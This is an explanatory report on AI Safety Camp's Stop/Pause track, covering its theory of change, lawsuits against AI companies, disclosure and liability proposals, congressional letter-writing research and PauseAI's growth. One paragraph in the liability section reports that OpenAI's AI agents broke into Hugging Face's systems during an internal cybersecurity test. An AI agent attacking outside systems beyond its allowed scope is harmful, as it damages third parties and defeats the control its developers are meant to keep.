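# AI Safety Camp projects on restricting AI corporations and pausing AI

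## The Stop/Pause track and the reasoning behind it

AI Safety Camp (AISC) is a part-time online programme in which small volunteer teams work for about three months on projects that they hope will reduce the risks of artificial intelligence. Linda Linsefors initiated the first camp in 2018, with Remmelt Ellen as a co-founder, and the two were running it together when the 9th edition opened in January 2024. Most teams do technical research, such as studying how language models work inside or trying to define mathematically what an agent is. A smaller group wants to use courts, legislatures, protest and publicity to slow or stop the companies that build AI. Ellen coordinates these projects, which make up the camp's Stop/Pause track.

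### How the camp works

Each edition takes most of a year. The organisers plan in August, and people apply to lead projects in September. Applicants revise their proposals in October, when the organisers comment on them, hold at least one call with every applicant who met the deadline, and judge the revised versions. In November the organisers publish the accepted proposals, and volunteers apply to join them. The project leads (also called research leads) interview these volunteers and settle their teams in December. Work runs from mid-January to late April and ends with several days of final presentations. Team members in the 9th edition (AISC9) had to set aside five hours a week, according to the call for applicants, *AI Safety Camp 2024*.

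Anyone with some research experience can apply to lead a project, including people unknown in the field. The organisers ask whether the project would make the world safer if it succeeded, whether a remote team could do it in three months, whether it could backfire (chiefly by making AI more capable), and whether the applicant has the skill and time to complete it. After that they mostly step away. Linsefors and Ellen (2023), in *Apply to lead a project during the next virtual AI Safety Camp*, told prospective leads that the two organisers were "just there at the start". A place in the camp therefore means only that a plan looked reasonable to an organiser in the autumn, not that the organisers steered the work or that the team finished it.

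With so little supervision, two people can run a large programme. AISC9 ended with the most participants (159) and the fewest staff (two) of any edition up to then. The 10th edition (AISC10), which ran from January to April 2025, received 405 applications for 32 projects, according to Ellen in *11th edition of AI Safety Camp*. Applications had risen by 65% and projects by 19%. By Ellen's rough count, each edition had about five projects in the Stop/Pause track and about five times as many outside it.

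### Two organisers, two streams

Linsefors and Ellen disagree about alignment, the problem of building AI systems that reliably do what people want. Linsefors thinks it is probably solvable but that researchers need more time. Ellen thinks nobody can build safe artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that could do nearly all the work people do. Ellen is therefore interested only in projects that aim to stop AI progress. For AISC9, Linsefors and Ellen split the programme into two streams, and each could accept projects without the other's agreement.

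In practice the gap was narrower than this suggests. Linsefors favours projects to slow AI down as long as the side effects are not too bad, and proposed listing them first on the camp's website to draw attention to them. Commenting on Ellen's fundraising appeal, Linsefors wrote that AI development needs to slow down because the field does not look on track to solve alignment in time, and that technical alignment work is also worth doing. A fellow organiser reported that they would not have rejected any of the projects Ellen had accepted so far. Linsefors took a break from organising after AISC10, and Ellen now coordinates the camp with Robert Kralisch, who looks after the conceptual and technical projects.

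The track has changed its name several times. Ellen recalls an early label, the "AI non-safety" stream. In the 2023 call for project leads it became "To not build uncontrollable AI", and Linsefors and Ellen gave the premise that AGI "cannot be controlled sufficiently (in time) to stay safe". The bracketed words extend the premise to cover the view that control is possible but will come too late. The call for team members, a little later, shortened the premise to "Given controllability limits". For AISC10 the heading was "Stop/Pause AI", which states a goal without specifying the reason for it. By then, *Invitation to lead a project at AI Safety Camp Virtual* described the purpose of the whole camp as ensuring that future AIs are "either reasonably safe or not built at all".

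Entry requirements changed more slowly. Through AISC10 the organisers applied the same experience requirement to everybody, which a year of a doctorate, an earlier AI safety research programme or a research internship could meet. This was a strange requirement for someone who wanted to run a lobbying campaign rather than experiments on language models. Ellen also asked that proposals to the track have a clear scope, help robustly to pause or stop AI, and take account of other communities' concerns. The organisers waited until the 11th edition, in 2026, to ask leads of projects "to stop harmful AI developments" to have overseen work of that kind already, or to bring a solid plan for recruiting people who had. That year's call, again titled *Invitation to lead a project at AI Safety Camp Virtual*, gives the example of organising tech workers to bargain collectively. None of the nine projects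 below had to meet the 2026 requirement.

| Edition | Project | Lead | What the proposal promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISC9 | Operational design domains | Igor Krawczuk | Guidelines and a proof of concept for confining a model to specified uses |
| AISC9 | Luddite Pro | Brian Penny | A news website on AI's effects on society, with resources for action |
| AISC9 | Restricting AI data laundering | Remmelt Ellen | Copyright takedown requests, groundwork for an EU lawsuit, a tool to find creators' works in training data |
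| AISC9 | Congressional messaging campaigns | Tristan Williams | A report on whether such campaigns work and, time permitting, a campaign |
| AISC10 | Growing PauseAI | Chris Gerrby | A strategy for gaining active members within 6 to 12 months |
| AISC10 | Grassroots communication and lobbying for PauseAI | Felix De Simone | Research on lobbying outside the US and on face-to-face persuasion |
| AISC10 | AI policy course | Marcel Mir Teijeiro | A course on gaps in copyright, privacy and liability law |
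| AISC10 | Building the "pause button" | None when advertised | A white paper on halting training runs above the scale of GPT-4 |
| AISC10 | Stop AI video sharing campaign | None when advertised | Short video ads reaching a million people a week |

The two projects without a lead needed one to go ahead. The video campaign found a team, and *AI Safety Camp 10 Outputs* (2025) includes its results but has no entry for the pause button project.

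### Ellen's theory of change

The organisers expect every project to have a theory of change, a chain of steps by which the work would lead to its goal. Ellen has one for the track as a whole, spread over several posts and proposals. Put in order, it runs like this:

1. **Safe control of AGI is unsolved and may be unsolvable.** Ellen, in *The Control Problem*, compares the search for it to the search for perpetual motion. The stronger claim, which Ellen shares with Forrest Landry, is that machinery able to reprogram and reproduce its own parts could never stay safe for humans.
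2. **Companies scale AI faster than safety research advances.** Scaling here means training and deploying models with ever more data, computing power and uses. Researchers chase after systems already on the market, and the problems they study keep opening into further problems that they can solve only in part. Ellen adds that companies use this research to look safe.
3. **Present harms are concrete, and people can act on them now.** Ellen defines safety as constraining a system's potential for harm, in whatever setting the system operates. A company that cannot design a product to spare its current users has, on this view, no sound basis for believing that a much larger version will spare future generations.
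4. **Other communities already oppose these harms.** Artists, workers, consumer organisations and environmentalists have their own reasons to resist, and some of them are already in court or on the streets.
5. **An alliance with them can restrict what scaling needs.** If enough groups limit the supply of data, the permitted uses and the computing power, companies cannot go on scaling.

Someone who rejects the impossibility claim can still accept most of this reasoning. Step 2 needs only the weak form of step 1, that nobody has solved the problem yet, because it compares two speeds and would hold whether the problem takes thirty years to solve or has no solution. Steps 3 and 4 are observations about existing products and people, not AGI. Step 5 is a political forecast, and whether it comes true does not depend on the theory of control. Ellen makes a version of this argument to sceptical donors,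 saying that even if alignment is solvable, slowing development allows time to work on it more rigorously.

How long a halt should last depends on whether the impossibility claim is true. If control is very hard but possible, the halt is a pause, and its value depends on what researchers do with the time. If control is impossible, the halt has to be permanent, and much alignment research looks useless or worse, since it helps shield companies from criticism. Linsefors and Ellen can therefore support the same campaign and still disagree about the technical projects that run alongside it.

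This reasoning is much less persuasive to people who think control is tractable or who want AGI soon. Austin Chen, who gave the camp a small donation, wrote under the same appeal that "AGI sooner would be good" might well be the right side to take. He also disliked how polarising talk of stopping and pausing is. Ellen replied that slowing AI need not be polarising where alignment researchers recognise the need for it, and asked why anyone would want AGI sooner.

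### The alliance with other communities

Before the alliance, Ellen planned to get laws passed against dangerous designs. Ellen then learned of many other ways to restrict AI through contact with other groups. In *What are ways to prevent development of dangerous AI?*, Ellen sorts them by the four inputs companies need in order to scale. The table lists those inputs beside the groups Ellen hopes to work with.

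| Input | Harm | Groups that object | Ellen's long-term limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Bots feed on personal data and spread fake posts | Creatives, privacy advocates | No machine takes data from people or their surroundings without express consent |
| Work | Cheap, sloppy automation | Workers, whistleblowers | No machine learns more than one job, and that only with workers' consent |
| Uses | Hyped and misused products | Consumer organisations, auditors | No machine acts where people live unless local people test and steer it |
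| Hardware | Energy use and pollution | Environmentalists, rural residents | No machine processes more than the data people select for a defined use |

The scheme is attractive because the groups don't have to agree on much. Each can act on its own complaint at the same time as the others, and every restriction it wins makes scaling a little harder. A supporter of Ellen's plan offered an analogy in 2023. Suppose an environmental group wants to stop a coal plant, and the people living nearby are suing because the plant lacks proper planning permission and would spoil the view. The group cares about carbon, not the view, but it would be foolish to turn the neighbours away, because their lawsuit still delays the developer and costs it money.

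The best evidence that such opposition exists and can hurt the industry now comes from data centres. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026) reports that more than 800 community groups in 49 US states are organising against data centre projects, more than twice as many as at the start of the year. Local opposition stalled more than $156 billion of planned construction in 2025 and blocked or delayed a further $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026. But the camp did not start this opposition, and the paper acknowledges that none of the residents is protesting against AI in the abstract. They object to drained water supplies and higher electricity bills, so a company that pays for its own power or builds in the next county may satisfy them.

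The plan's main weakness is that allies may settle, as critics saw early. One pointed out in 2023 that fair royalties or a universal basic income might satisfy artists without reducing the risk of extinction. Ellen answered that companies and governments would never pay on that scale, and that artists want companies to ask before training on their work, as well as pay them. That is a fair reply about artists, though some may say yes when asked. The objection is harder to answer for hardware. Another critic remarked that an AI running on nuclear or geothermal power is no less dangerous than one running on coal. Ellen agreed, and said that environmentalists would also care about chemical pollution and local destruction from making and running the machines. They might, but the alliance would still lose them if data centres became clean enough, and the AI would be no safer.

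Ellen hoped that unconditional funding for artists would ease the quarrel between AI ethics researchers, who study harms already happening, and people in AI safety who worry about extinction. Joint action since then has not always gone smoothly. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* describes a UK protest on 28 February held by PauseAI, a volunteer movement for an international halt to the most powerful AI systems, and Pull the Plug, a left-leaning group. Phil Hazelden, a programmer who fears that AI threatens humanity's existence, attended and found most of the speeches "frankly dumb". The mood was generally hostile to big technology companies, and Hazelden did not want to support that. One unhappy protester is thin evidence, but it shows that an alliance can alienate people on the side that proposed it.

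The track did little to build the alliance directly during AISC9 and AISC10. The clearest example was Ellen's own data laundering project, which recruited lawyers and coders to assist an underground coalition of artists, writers, programmers and machine learning researchers. Only the 11th edition had a project dedicated to uniting the groups. *AI Safety Camp 11* lists a team led by Finn that would write to hundreds of people and organisations campaigning against AI's harms, from artists to religious leaders, and try to unite them.

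### The projects Ellen asked for

Before AISC10, Ellen invited four kinds of proposals, which fit the chain fairly well. Research projects would work out a neglected reason for restricting AI. Ellen's example was a formal model of why nobody could contain AGI, which addresses step 1. AISC10 ran that project with Ellen as lead, but listed it under risk evaluation rather than in this track. Engineering projects would demonstrate that models are already unsafe, or define a scope narrow enough for engineers to make one safe. The operational design domains team had tried to define such a scope, which supports step 3 and the limits on uses in step 5. Outreach projects, modeled on the congressional messaging project, would hold sustained discussions with a specific group of concerned people (steps 4 and 5). Direct action projects would expose the mass violation of a civil right and offer legal means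 to restrict the companies responsible, using a harm from step 3 as grounds for a restriction under step 5. None of the four kinds would test step 2, although much of the urgency depends on it.

The AISC10 projects departed from the theory in one respect, because four of the five worked towards a worldwide halt. These were the two projects for PauseAI, the pause button, and the video campaign, which was meant to mobilise people for Stop AI. Stop AI, a protest group, demands a permanent global ban on developing artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, according to its project description in *AI Safety Camp 11*. In 2023, Ellen had argued that a global pause was almost intractable because so many governments and companies would have to agree, pointing to the 22 years between the first efforts at nuclear non-proliferation in 1946 and the treaty of 1968. Ellen advised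 pursuing many smaller restrictions in parallel, including lawsuits. However, the camp chooses from the projects people propose, and for 2025 several people proposed working on a global pause.

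## Lawsuits and product-safety limits as ways to slow AI companies

Lawsuits came first among the smaller restrictions Ellen favoured, because artists and writers were already filing them. A lawsuit starts with a group that has been harmed, such as illustrators who find that a company copied their pictures to train an image generator that now competes with them. The group then identifies an existing law the company broke, such as copyright, privacy or employment law. If the group wins, a court orders the company to pay damages or issues an injunction requiring it to do or stop doing something. The company then halts the training, withdraws the model, or pays for a licence and carries on.

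A lawsuit slows AI development directly only if it leads to a halt. A payment slows it only if the sum is large compared with what the company can raise. Whether a court orders a halt depends partly on the country. Since the US Supreme Court decided *eBay v. MercExchange* in 2006, American claimants who want an injunction have had to show that money would not be an adequate remedy. German courts normally grant an injunction when they find an infringement that could recur.

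### Why Ellen preferred courts to new rules

Ellen gave several reasons in 2023 for going to court. The laws already exist, so nobody has to wait for a legislature or an international agreement. Lobbyists can weaken a bill, but a company facing a lawsuit can only try to win it. A judge decides whether the company caused a particular damage, which Ellen expected to be less divisive than arguing about whether AI threatens humanity. And under rules about future risks, companies often assess those risks themselves. Ellen cited Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, under which the company's staff and board judge whether a model is too dangerous. Ellen's model for the lawsuits was the Sierra Club, a US environmental organisation that sued one coal plant after another over whatever violations it could find.

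One critic replied that almost nothing restricted scaling in 2023, so regulation could hardly make things worse. Ellen thought this was the wrong comparison, because weak rules can take the place of stronger ones that a government would otherwise have passed.

Lawsuits over data were to come first, then those over misuse of models, then those over environmental harm. Ellen counted more than 25 organisations already acting for people whose data AI companies had taken, and violations of copyright, privacy and work contracts looked fairly easy to prove. Misuse was harder, partly because AI companies' agreements with developers who build on their models make it less clear who is liable. Ellen expected environmental cases to take years to arrive.

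### The 2023 funding proposal

In mid-2023, before the track existed, Ellen tried to raise money for an organisation that would help other people bring these cases. The proposal, on the charity-funding site Manifund, had five budget lines totalling $218,000.

| Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|
| Six months' pay for Ellen as coordinator | $40,000 |
| Pay for Tony Trupia, who was campaigning against OpenAI and suing it without a lawyer | $40,000 |
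| Research for a class action by data workers against OpenAI | $45,000 |
| Research for a European copyright case | $45,000 |
| Two legal experts for four weeks, to compare legal routes in Europe | $48,000 |

The proposal lists Ellen's earlier conversations with leaders of the Authors Guild, the Concept Art Association and other groups, and a Legal Actions Day that Ellen co-organised in Brussels. The Brussels meetings produced two leads. The head of litigation at an organisation concerned with humanity's long-term future would probably hire the two experts if a donor paid, and the Good Lobby was helping to find lawyers to give free initial advice on a European case.

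Manifund's donors do not seem to have funded the lawsuit proposal. Ellen's account on the site lists donations to the 10th, 11th and 12th editions of the camp but none to the proposal. One commenter, Kerry Vaughan, offered $500 outside the site as a show of support. Another, J C, would rather have paid Ellen to lead a protest march than to coordinate and build relationships for future cases.

### The data laundering project and its policy paper

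Ellen turned the data part of the plan into a volunteer project at AISC9 for up to five lawyers and coders. The track uses "data laundering" to mean training commercial models on scraped works or personal data without consent. Ellen assumed that an injunction against a company doing this would pause the training and deployment of its large models.

The lawyers were to do research for an EU lawsuit and send websites takedown requests to remove infringing copies under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act. One such request forced the removal of Books3, a dataset of books from pirate sites, but takedowns don't affect copies that AI companies have already downloaded. The coders were to improve existing software so that creators could check whether a training dataset contained their work.

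There is no public record of a takedown request, an EU lawsuit or a finished checking tool from the team. The project was recruiting for the Creative Rights Coalition, whose wiki describes plans for letter-writing, public education and networking. The wiki's home page lists no legal action. AI Safety Camp still gave later applicants the project's plan as one of four example proposals.

The project's only visible product is probably a policy paper. In 2024 Ellen cited "last round's policy paper" as a model of direct action, without giving its title. The best candidate is *MILD* ("minimal item-level documentation"), a specification sent to the US standards agency NIST in response to President Biden's executive order on AI. *MILD* lists no authors and does not mention the camp. But *Funding case AI Safety Camp 11* includes it among Ellen's projects to slow AI, and records a $10,000 grant to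 an AISC9 project called "Data Disclosure". NIST's file name for the paper also includes "AGI inherent non-safety", the name of an earlier camp project.

People who want to sue often can't tell whether a company copied their work. Publishing the whole dataset would let them check, but it would also let competitors take the data. MILD would instead require the company to publish a short record for each book, article or picture it took from others, stating where and when it got the item and on what legal basis. Each record would also contain a hash, a fingerprint computed from the file. A photographer could compute the hash of a picture and search the records for a match. Resizing a picture completely changes an ordinary hash, so the records would also include a content code that stays similar for similar files.

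This would have made lawsuits easier to prepare, but it would not have restricted training, as an injunction pausing large models would. According to the specification, AI companies could even benefit by using it to avoid costly litigation and compete without cutting corners. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) identifies two further problems with disclosure rules in general: somebody has to check that the disclosures are accurate, and a company can comply fully without changing how it treats the people whose data it uses.

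MILD had little time to influence US policy because President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025. The EU did introduce a much looser disclosure duty. Under the European Commission's July 2025 template, companies summarize their sources, including the web domains they scraped most, but need not record each work.

### Is commercial training illegal in Europe?

Ellen wanted a European case because the law looked stronger there, and wrote in 2023 that commercial text and data mining is illegal in the EU. This is wrong as a general statement, because a 2019 directive contains two exceptions that permit automated copying for analysis. One covers scientific research, and the other covers any other purpose, including commercial mining, unless the rightholder has opted out (European Copyright Society, 2025).

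Ellen also relied on a provision under which exceptions must not harm rightholders' legitimate interests or conflict with the normal exploitation of their work. An image generator that takes commissions away from the artists whose work it was trained on arguably does both. But this argument would narrow the exception only if a court accepted it.

German courts have so far given it little support. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a non-profit that had downloaded one of his pictures while building a dataset of almost six billion captioned images. The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed the claim in September 2024 under the research exception. Ellen had argued that LAION could not rely on that exception because Stability AI, a commercial company, gave it money and computing power. The court found no proof that a commercial company controlled LAION's work. In December 2025 the higher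 court in Hamburg upheld the result and held that the general exception also applied, because a photo agency had banned scraping in its terms of use but not in a form that machines could read in 2021. Kneschke could still appeal. The case was about assembling a dataset, so it did not settle whether training a commercial model on one is lawful.

Rightholders did better when they could show that a model reproduced their work. The two exceptions cover copying for mining, and *Infringing AI* (2024) concludes that they do not extend to later acts such as generating outputs. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI in a suit by GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany. ChatGPT could repeat the lyrics of nine well-known German songs almost word for word, and the court held that a model that has memorised lyrics contains copies that the mining exception does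 not cover. It granted an injunction covering only those nine songs, and OpenAI could appeal.

No copyright case is known to have stopped the training of a leading model, though privacy law has come closer. In August 2024 Ireland's data protection regulator took X to the High Court, and X agreed to stop training its Grok model on about three months of EU users' public posts. The agreement restricted one source of data, but Grok's development continued. In May 2025 a Cologne court refused a German consumer association's request for an injunction to stop Meta from training on Europeans' public posts.

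### Payment instead of a halt

Critics had warned Ellen that fair payment might satisfy artists without reducing the risk of extinction. *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the largest copyright settlement with an AI company by the end of 2025, is an example of such payment. Three writers sued Anthropic in August 2024. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that training on their books was fair use, which US law allows without permission, but that Anthropic had no right to build a library from pirated copies. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion for about 482,460 works. It had just raised $13 billion and said its revenue was running at more than $5 billion a year.

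| Comparison | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Payment per work, before legal fees | $1.5 billion ÷ 482,460 | About $3,110 |
| Share of the new funding | $1.5 billion ÷ $13 billion | 11.5% |
| Share of a year's revenue | $1.5 billion ÷ $5 billion | 30%, or under four months |
| Highest damages the law allowed | 482,460 × $150,000 | $72.4 billion |

The last line shows why lawsuits can frighten a company. US law sets damages for each work, up to $150,000 for wilful infringement, so copying on this scale could in theory have cost Anthropic more than five times what it had just raised. Even a small chance of that was a good reason to settle. But Anthropic could afford the settlement, which required it to destroy the pirated files but not the models. It could also keep training on books it bought. It had already been buying printed books in bulk, cutting off the bindings and scanning the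 pages, which Alsup had also ruled lawful.

This weakens the comparison with neighbours suing to stop a coal plant. The commenter who made the comparison pointed out that new sites for a power station are hard to find, so a delay may end the project, but a company that loses a pirated book can buy a legal copy. The comparison would work better for material that has no substitute or whose owners refuse to sell, and Ellen says that artists want the right to refuse. In *Bartz*, though, the money went to authors whose books Anthropic had already used.

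### Bad precedents, slow courts and lost friends

Losing a case can make the next one harder. One critic cited Lina Khan, who brought cases against technology companies as head of the US Federal Trade Commission. In the critic's view, the cases the agency lost left it weaker. Ellen agreed, having already named this danger in the funding proposal, and answered that cases should be prepared carefully. Ellen pointed to technical errors in an early US suit over the image generator Stable Diffusion, and added that European judges consider earlier decisions even when they aren't bound by them.

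*Kadrey v. Meta* supports the warning. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in June 2025, but wrote that the plaintiffs had made the wrong arguments and that training on copyrighted books without permission would often be illegal. The ruling formally affected only the thirteen authors who had sued. But a briefing for the Virginia General Assembly grouped it with Alsup's decision, described both as signals that training is fair use if a company obtained the material legally, and left out Chhabria's reservations.

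Speed was another worry. A supporter of a global pause asked whether any case would finish within 6 to 12 months, and offered to contribute money if so. Ellen, who expected a global pause to take much longer, replied that each lawsuit has few parties and an established procedure. *Bartz* reached a settlement in just over a year, which is fast, but Kneschke's case over a single photograph took more than two years to reach an appeal judgment. Companies can train several generations of models in that time.

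Some people in AI safety feared that lawsuits would turn sympathetic employees of AI companies against them. One commenter accepted protests and calls for a moratorium but expected "nuisance lawsuits" to look like bad faith. J C added that friendly relations had given safety researchers trust and some direct influence over decisions. Ellen answered that these relations had mainly helped the companies grow, and that safety advocates had more leverage when the companies were start-ups that needed their money and recruits. Ellen also noted that animal welfare groups negotiate with companies while raising public pressure on them. The first commenter then agreed that the old approach had relied too much on insiders, and wanted both kinds of pressure. The camp's own project never sued anyone, so it provides no evidence on how employees would react.

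### Permitting only specified uses

Two other projects dealt with what companies may do with a model after training it. The AISC9 team led by Igor Krawczuk borrowed a concept from self-driving car engineering, the operational design domain, which is the set of conditions in which a car is built to drive safely, such as certain roads, speeds and weather. Developers of language models usually release a model for almost any purpose and then try to block the bad uses. Krawczuk wanted to list the permitted uses instead and rule out everything else. The team was to draft guidelines, divide real uses into well-defined domains, study identity checks and levels of access for users, and build a working example.

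A specified domain would also give a judge a standard to apply. If a company sold a model for summarising invoices and it gave medical advice, the model would plainly have left its domain. With a general-purpose chatbot, lawyers first have to argue about what the product is for. But companies sell these models because they can do many things, so few would accept such a limit unless a law or the threat of damages made them. Ellen later recommended the project as an example to follow, but neither the guidelines nor the working example appears to be public.

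According to *AI Safety Camp 10*, Marcel Mir Teijeiro's AISC10 course on gaps in copyright, privacy and liability law was also meant to cover automated decisions in areas such as employment and housing. The argument about liability is that a developer has less reason to be careful if it does not pay for the damage its system causes. At the end of the edition, the team described a modular course that maps the people involved in deploying AI in high-stakes sectors and proposes ways to divide responsibility among them. The course was still in development, according to the summary, and there is no sign that anyone has taught it.

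The law has moved in the direction the team wanted. New EU rules, which apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, make software producers liable for harm from defective products even without proof of negligence. Lawsuits can also lead companies to change a product before any verdict. Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to invented characters, stopped offering open-ended chats to under-18s in November 2025, after families sued it over the deaths of teenagers.

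A critic of Ellen's plan argued that liability comes too late for an AI that becomes dangerous suddenly, especially if this happens inside the company before release. Ellen thought that scenario unlikely, arguing that a model does harm through its interactions with the world. US states are now testing how far liability reaches for a product already on sale. In October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that it had presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not (Tech Policy Press, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, October 2026).

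California's suit is closer to the critic's scenario. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, during an internal cybersecurity test. The state alleges that inadequate safeguards made the attack foreseeable, according to *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (Los Angeles Times, November 2026). The suit shows that a state can sue over a system still being tested, but California could sue only after the agents had attacked someone else's computers. The camp had no part in any of these suits.

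## Protest, lobbying and public communication projects

Six of the nine Stop/Pause projects aimed to help campaigners ask legislatures to prevent harm, whereas courts usually act after it has happened. The projects relied on a familiar sequence, which starts when a movement reaches many people through news, videos or conversations in the street. Some of them join, and the movement asks them to do something a politician will notice, such as writing a letter or marching. The politician then concludes that voters care about the issue and that acting on it is safe.

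The plan for the Stop AI video campaign illustrates the middle of this sequence. Each advertisement would link to a regular online call, where organisers would ask participants to join a protest, donate, record their own advertisement, or invite three people to the next call. If everyone invited three people and one in three came, the next call would have as many newcomers as this one had participants. If fewer came, each wave would be smaller than the last and the campaign would have to keep finding new viewers.

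PauseAI's leaders think people working on AI safety have neglected the last step. They believe politicians already hear good arguments about AI but have no political reason to act on them. Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with PauseAI's position at a conference it held there in February 2026, but asked for more public support.

### A pause or a permanent ban

Joep Meindertsma started PauseAI in 2023 as a server on the chat service Discord. PauseAI wants a binding international treaty that pauses the development of the most advanced general-purpose AI for as long as necessary. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, had called for a pause of only six months in an open letter that year. PauseAI US, which Holly Elmore helped found, is a separate organisation with its own leaders and a similar demand.

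Will Petillo, who introduced new volunteers to PauseAI, explained on the podcast Into AI Safety in May 2025 why the group focuses on the training of the largest models. Only a few companies can afford this training, which takes place at a few sites and uses hardware from a few suppliers. Once a model is released, other people build many products on it, each with its own effects, so stopping one training run is much simpler than policing everything that follows. Petillo accepted that stopping training would also delay the good effects.

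Stop AI wants the ban to be permanent. Its members argue that before anyone builds superintelligence, nobody could prove by experiment that it would stay safe forever. They also argue that nobody could shut it down afterwards. These arguments are close to the impossibility claim that Ellen shares with Landry.

PauseAI holds marches to show how many supporters it has, and PauseAI US tells its volunteers to follow the law strictly. Stop AI's members instead block the entrances of AI companies and accept arrest. One member went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters in autumn 2025, according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*.

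### Do letters to Congress work?

Tristan Williams's AISC9 team asked whether people can influence policy by contacting their member of the US Congress. The project plan, *Assessing the Potential of Congressional Messaging Campaigns for AIS*, had three possible stopping points. Within five weeks, the team would publish a report on whether such campaigns work. Within eight weeks, it would design a campaign for AI safety and ask outsiders to criticise it. Within thirteen weeks, it would launch the campaign, probably as a website. Williams had spent a year as a policy research assistant and planned to drop the project unless somebody with more policy experience joined.

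The team held ten conversations with current and former congressional staff and did about 50 hours of research. Most of the AI policy organisations it talked to were neutral or positive about the idea, but none was focusing on it.

The team argued for writing letters because legislators often misjudge what their voters think. In a 1963 study, Warren Miller and Donald Stokes compared opinion in each district with the representative's impression of it. The correlation, which would be 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.63 on civil rights but only 0.19 on foreign affairs and 0.17 on social welfare. A legislator may therefore learn something new from a letter about an unfamiliar subject such as AI. This helps campaigners only if most voters agree with them, and the team cited several polls in which large majorities of Americans wanted more regulation of AI.

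| Type of contact | What the team found |
|---|---|
| Visit in person | Probably the most effective. In a 2010 survey, 97% of staffers said a visit would have some or a lot of influence on an undecided lawmaker |
| Personal letter, email or call | Probably almost as effective, especially with a personal story and one specific request |
| Template email | As many as 90% of the messages legislators receive. Possibly worse than sending nothing |
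| Social media post | Conflicting evidence. Offices almost never record posts in the system they use for letters |

Personal messages work better because legislators judge how much a writer cares by the effort behind the message. Offices often report only the issues that brought in the most mail in a given period, so it helps if supporters write in the same week, well before a vote. The best targets are undecided or junior members and those in competitive districts.

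The strongest evidence comes from two state legislatures. In Michigan, researchers randomly chose which legislators would receive messages from constituents, and the messages raised the probability of support for a bill by 12%. In a similar study in New Hampshire, the increase was 20%. But these legislators represent far fewer people than members of Congress, and the team concluded that contact works better in small constituencies.

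The team found little direct measurement of how messages affect Congress. It relied on a survey in which 70% of offices said that fewer than 50 personal messages could be enough to have an effect, but it described that effect inconsistently. Its summary says the messages would get an undecided member to take the requested action, while the main text says only that they would prompt the office to consider it. The survey also records staffers' opinions of their own offices. A 2015 dissertation by the political scientist Abernathy tested several factors that might affect how well messages work, and most made no detectable difference.

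The team's main example of success is also less impressive than it looks. In 1984 the House of Representatives voted 323 to 53 for a $10 billion bill to clean up hazardous waste, but the Senate did not act on it. In 1985 the House replaced a similar bill with a much weaker one. The Sierra Club then mobilised its members in more than 200 districts, and five months later a stronger version passed by 391 to 33. The campaign may well have made the difference, but a large majority had already supported such a bill the year before, whereas no comparable majority has ever voted to halt AI.

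The team concluded that emailing a legislator is worth the few minutes it takes, and that doubts about its effect are a better reason to limit the time spent on it than to skip it. The planned campaign had not run when the team published its report. The team still hoped to build a website and was collecting addresses for a mailing list.

### A news site, flyers and two missing reports

Brian Penny's news site Luddite Pro, the other communication project at AISC9, would have worked on the first step of the sequence by reaching people who were not yet part of any movement. It is unclear how far the team got. The name was a risky choice for a campaign that needs broad support. PauseAI lists being seen as Luddites among the ways its own movement could fail, and avoids associating itself with general hostility to AI.

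At AISC10, Chris Gerrby's five-person team was to study how other movements had grown quickly, compare their tactics with PauseAI's, and turn the findings into a growth strategy. The camp reported the results in a single sentence, writing that the project explored several ways of scaling the movement. It did not mention a finished strategy or any new members.

The camp's list of results describes no findings from Felix De Simone's research on foreign lobbying and face-to-face persuasion. De Simone later arranged meetings with congressional staff for at least 60 volunteers at a 2026 conference in Washington. This was part of De Simone's job as organising director of PauseAI US, and the lobbying study was meant to cover countries other than the United States.

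The "pause button" project had no lead when the camp advertised it and probably never ran. It was meant to produce a white paper, for officials attending AI safety summits, on points in the AI chip supply chain where governments could enforce a halt.

The Stop AI team has the most completed work to show, though it departed from its plan. It had proposed advertisements of 30 seconds to a minute in which experts, celebrities and people such as nurses, teachers and construction workers would explain why they wanted to stop AI. The team made short videos and posts about AI companies' recklessness, but reported no viewing figures to compare with its target of a million people a week. It also gave talks, and spoke to thousands of people while handing out flyers in San Francisco several days a week for three months.

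A conversation in the street may persuade someone more than half a minute of video, so thousands of conversations could be worth many more views. The team did not report how many of these people came to a call or a protest, but research on other movements suggests that few did. The sociologist Doug McAdam studied applicants to Freedom Summer, a dangerous 1964 campaign to register Black voters in Mississippi. All the applicants believed in the cause, but those who went were more likely than those who withdrew to know other participants and to have organised before. Strangers who are handed a flyer have no such ties, although the original plan to ask each recruit to invite three people would have created some.

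### How PauseAI grew, and its money

PauseAI grew after AISC10. By mid-2026 it had groups in more than 15 countries, and about 200 people a month were applying to volunteer. Its French branch had over a hundred paying members and its own staff. PauseAI's leaders attribute this growth to organisers who train other organisers, to conferences, and to a new structure with a small paid team under Maxime Fournes. The camp's growth team may have contributed ideas, but no public evidence connects its work to these results.

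The movement's lobbying also went well beyond what the camp planned. Twelve national groups ran a joint campaign around an AI summit in India, and supporters used a tool called Activoice to send thousands of emails to politicians in fourteen countries. PauseAI says the tool lets people send a personalised email in under a minute. This is hard to reconcile with the AISC9 team's findings. If legislators judge concern by effort, such an email should not count for much. PauseAI replies that politicians look mainly at how many people write and how committed they seem, and that experienced volunteers can make the detailed case in meetings. PauseAI has counted the emails sent but has not shown that they changed any votes.

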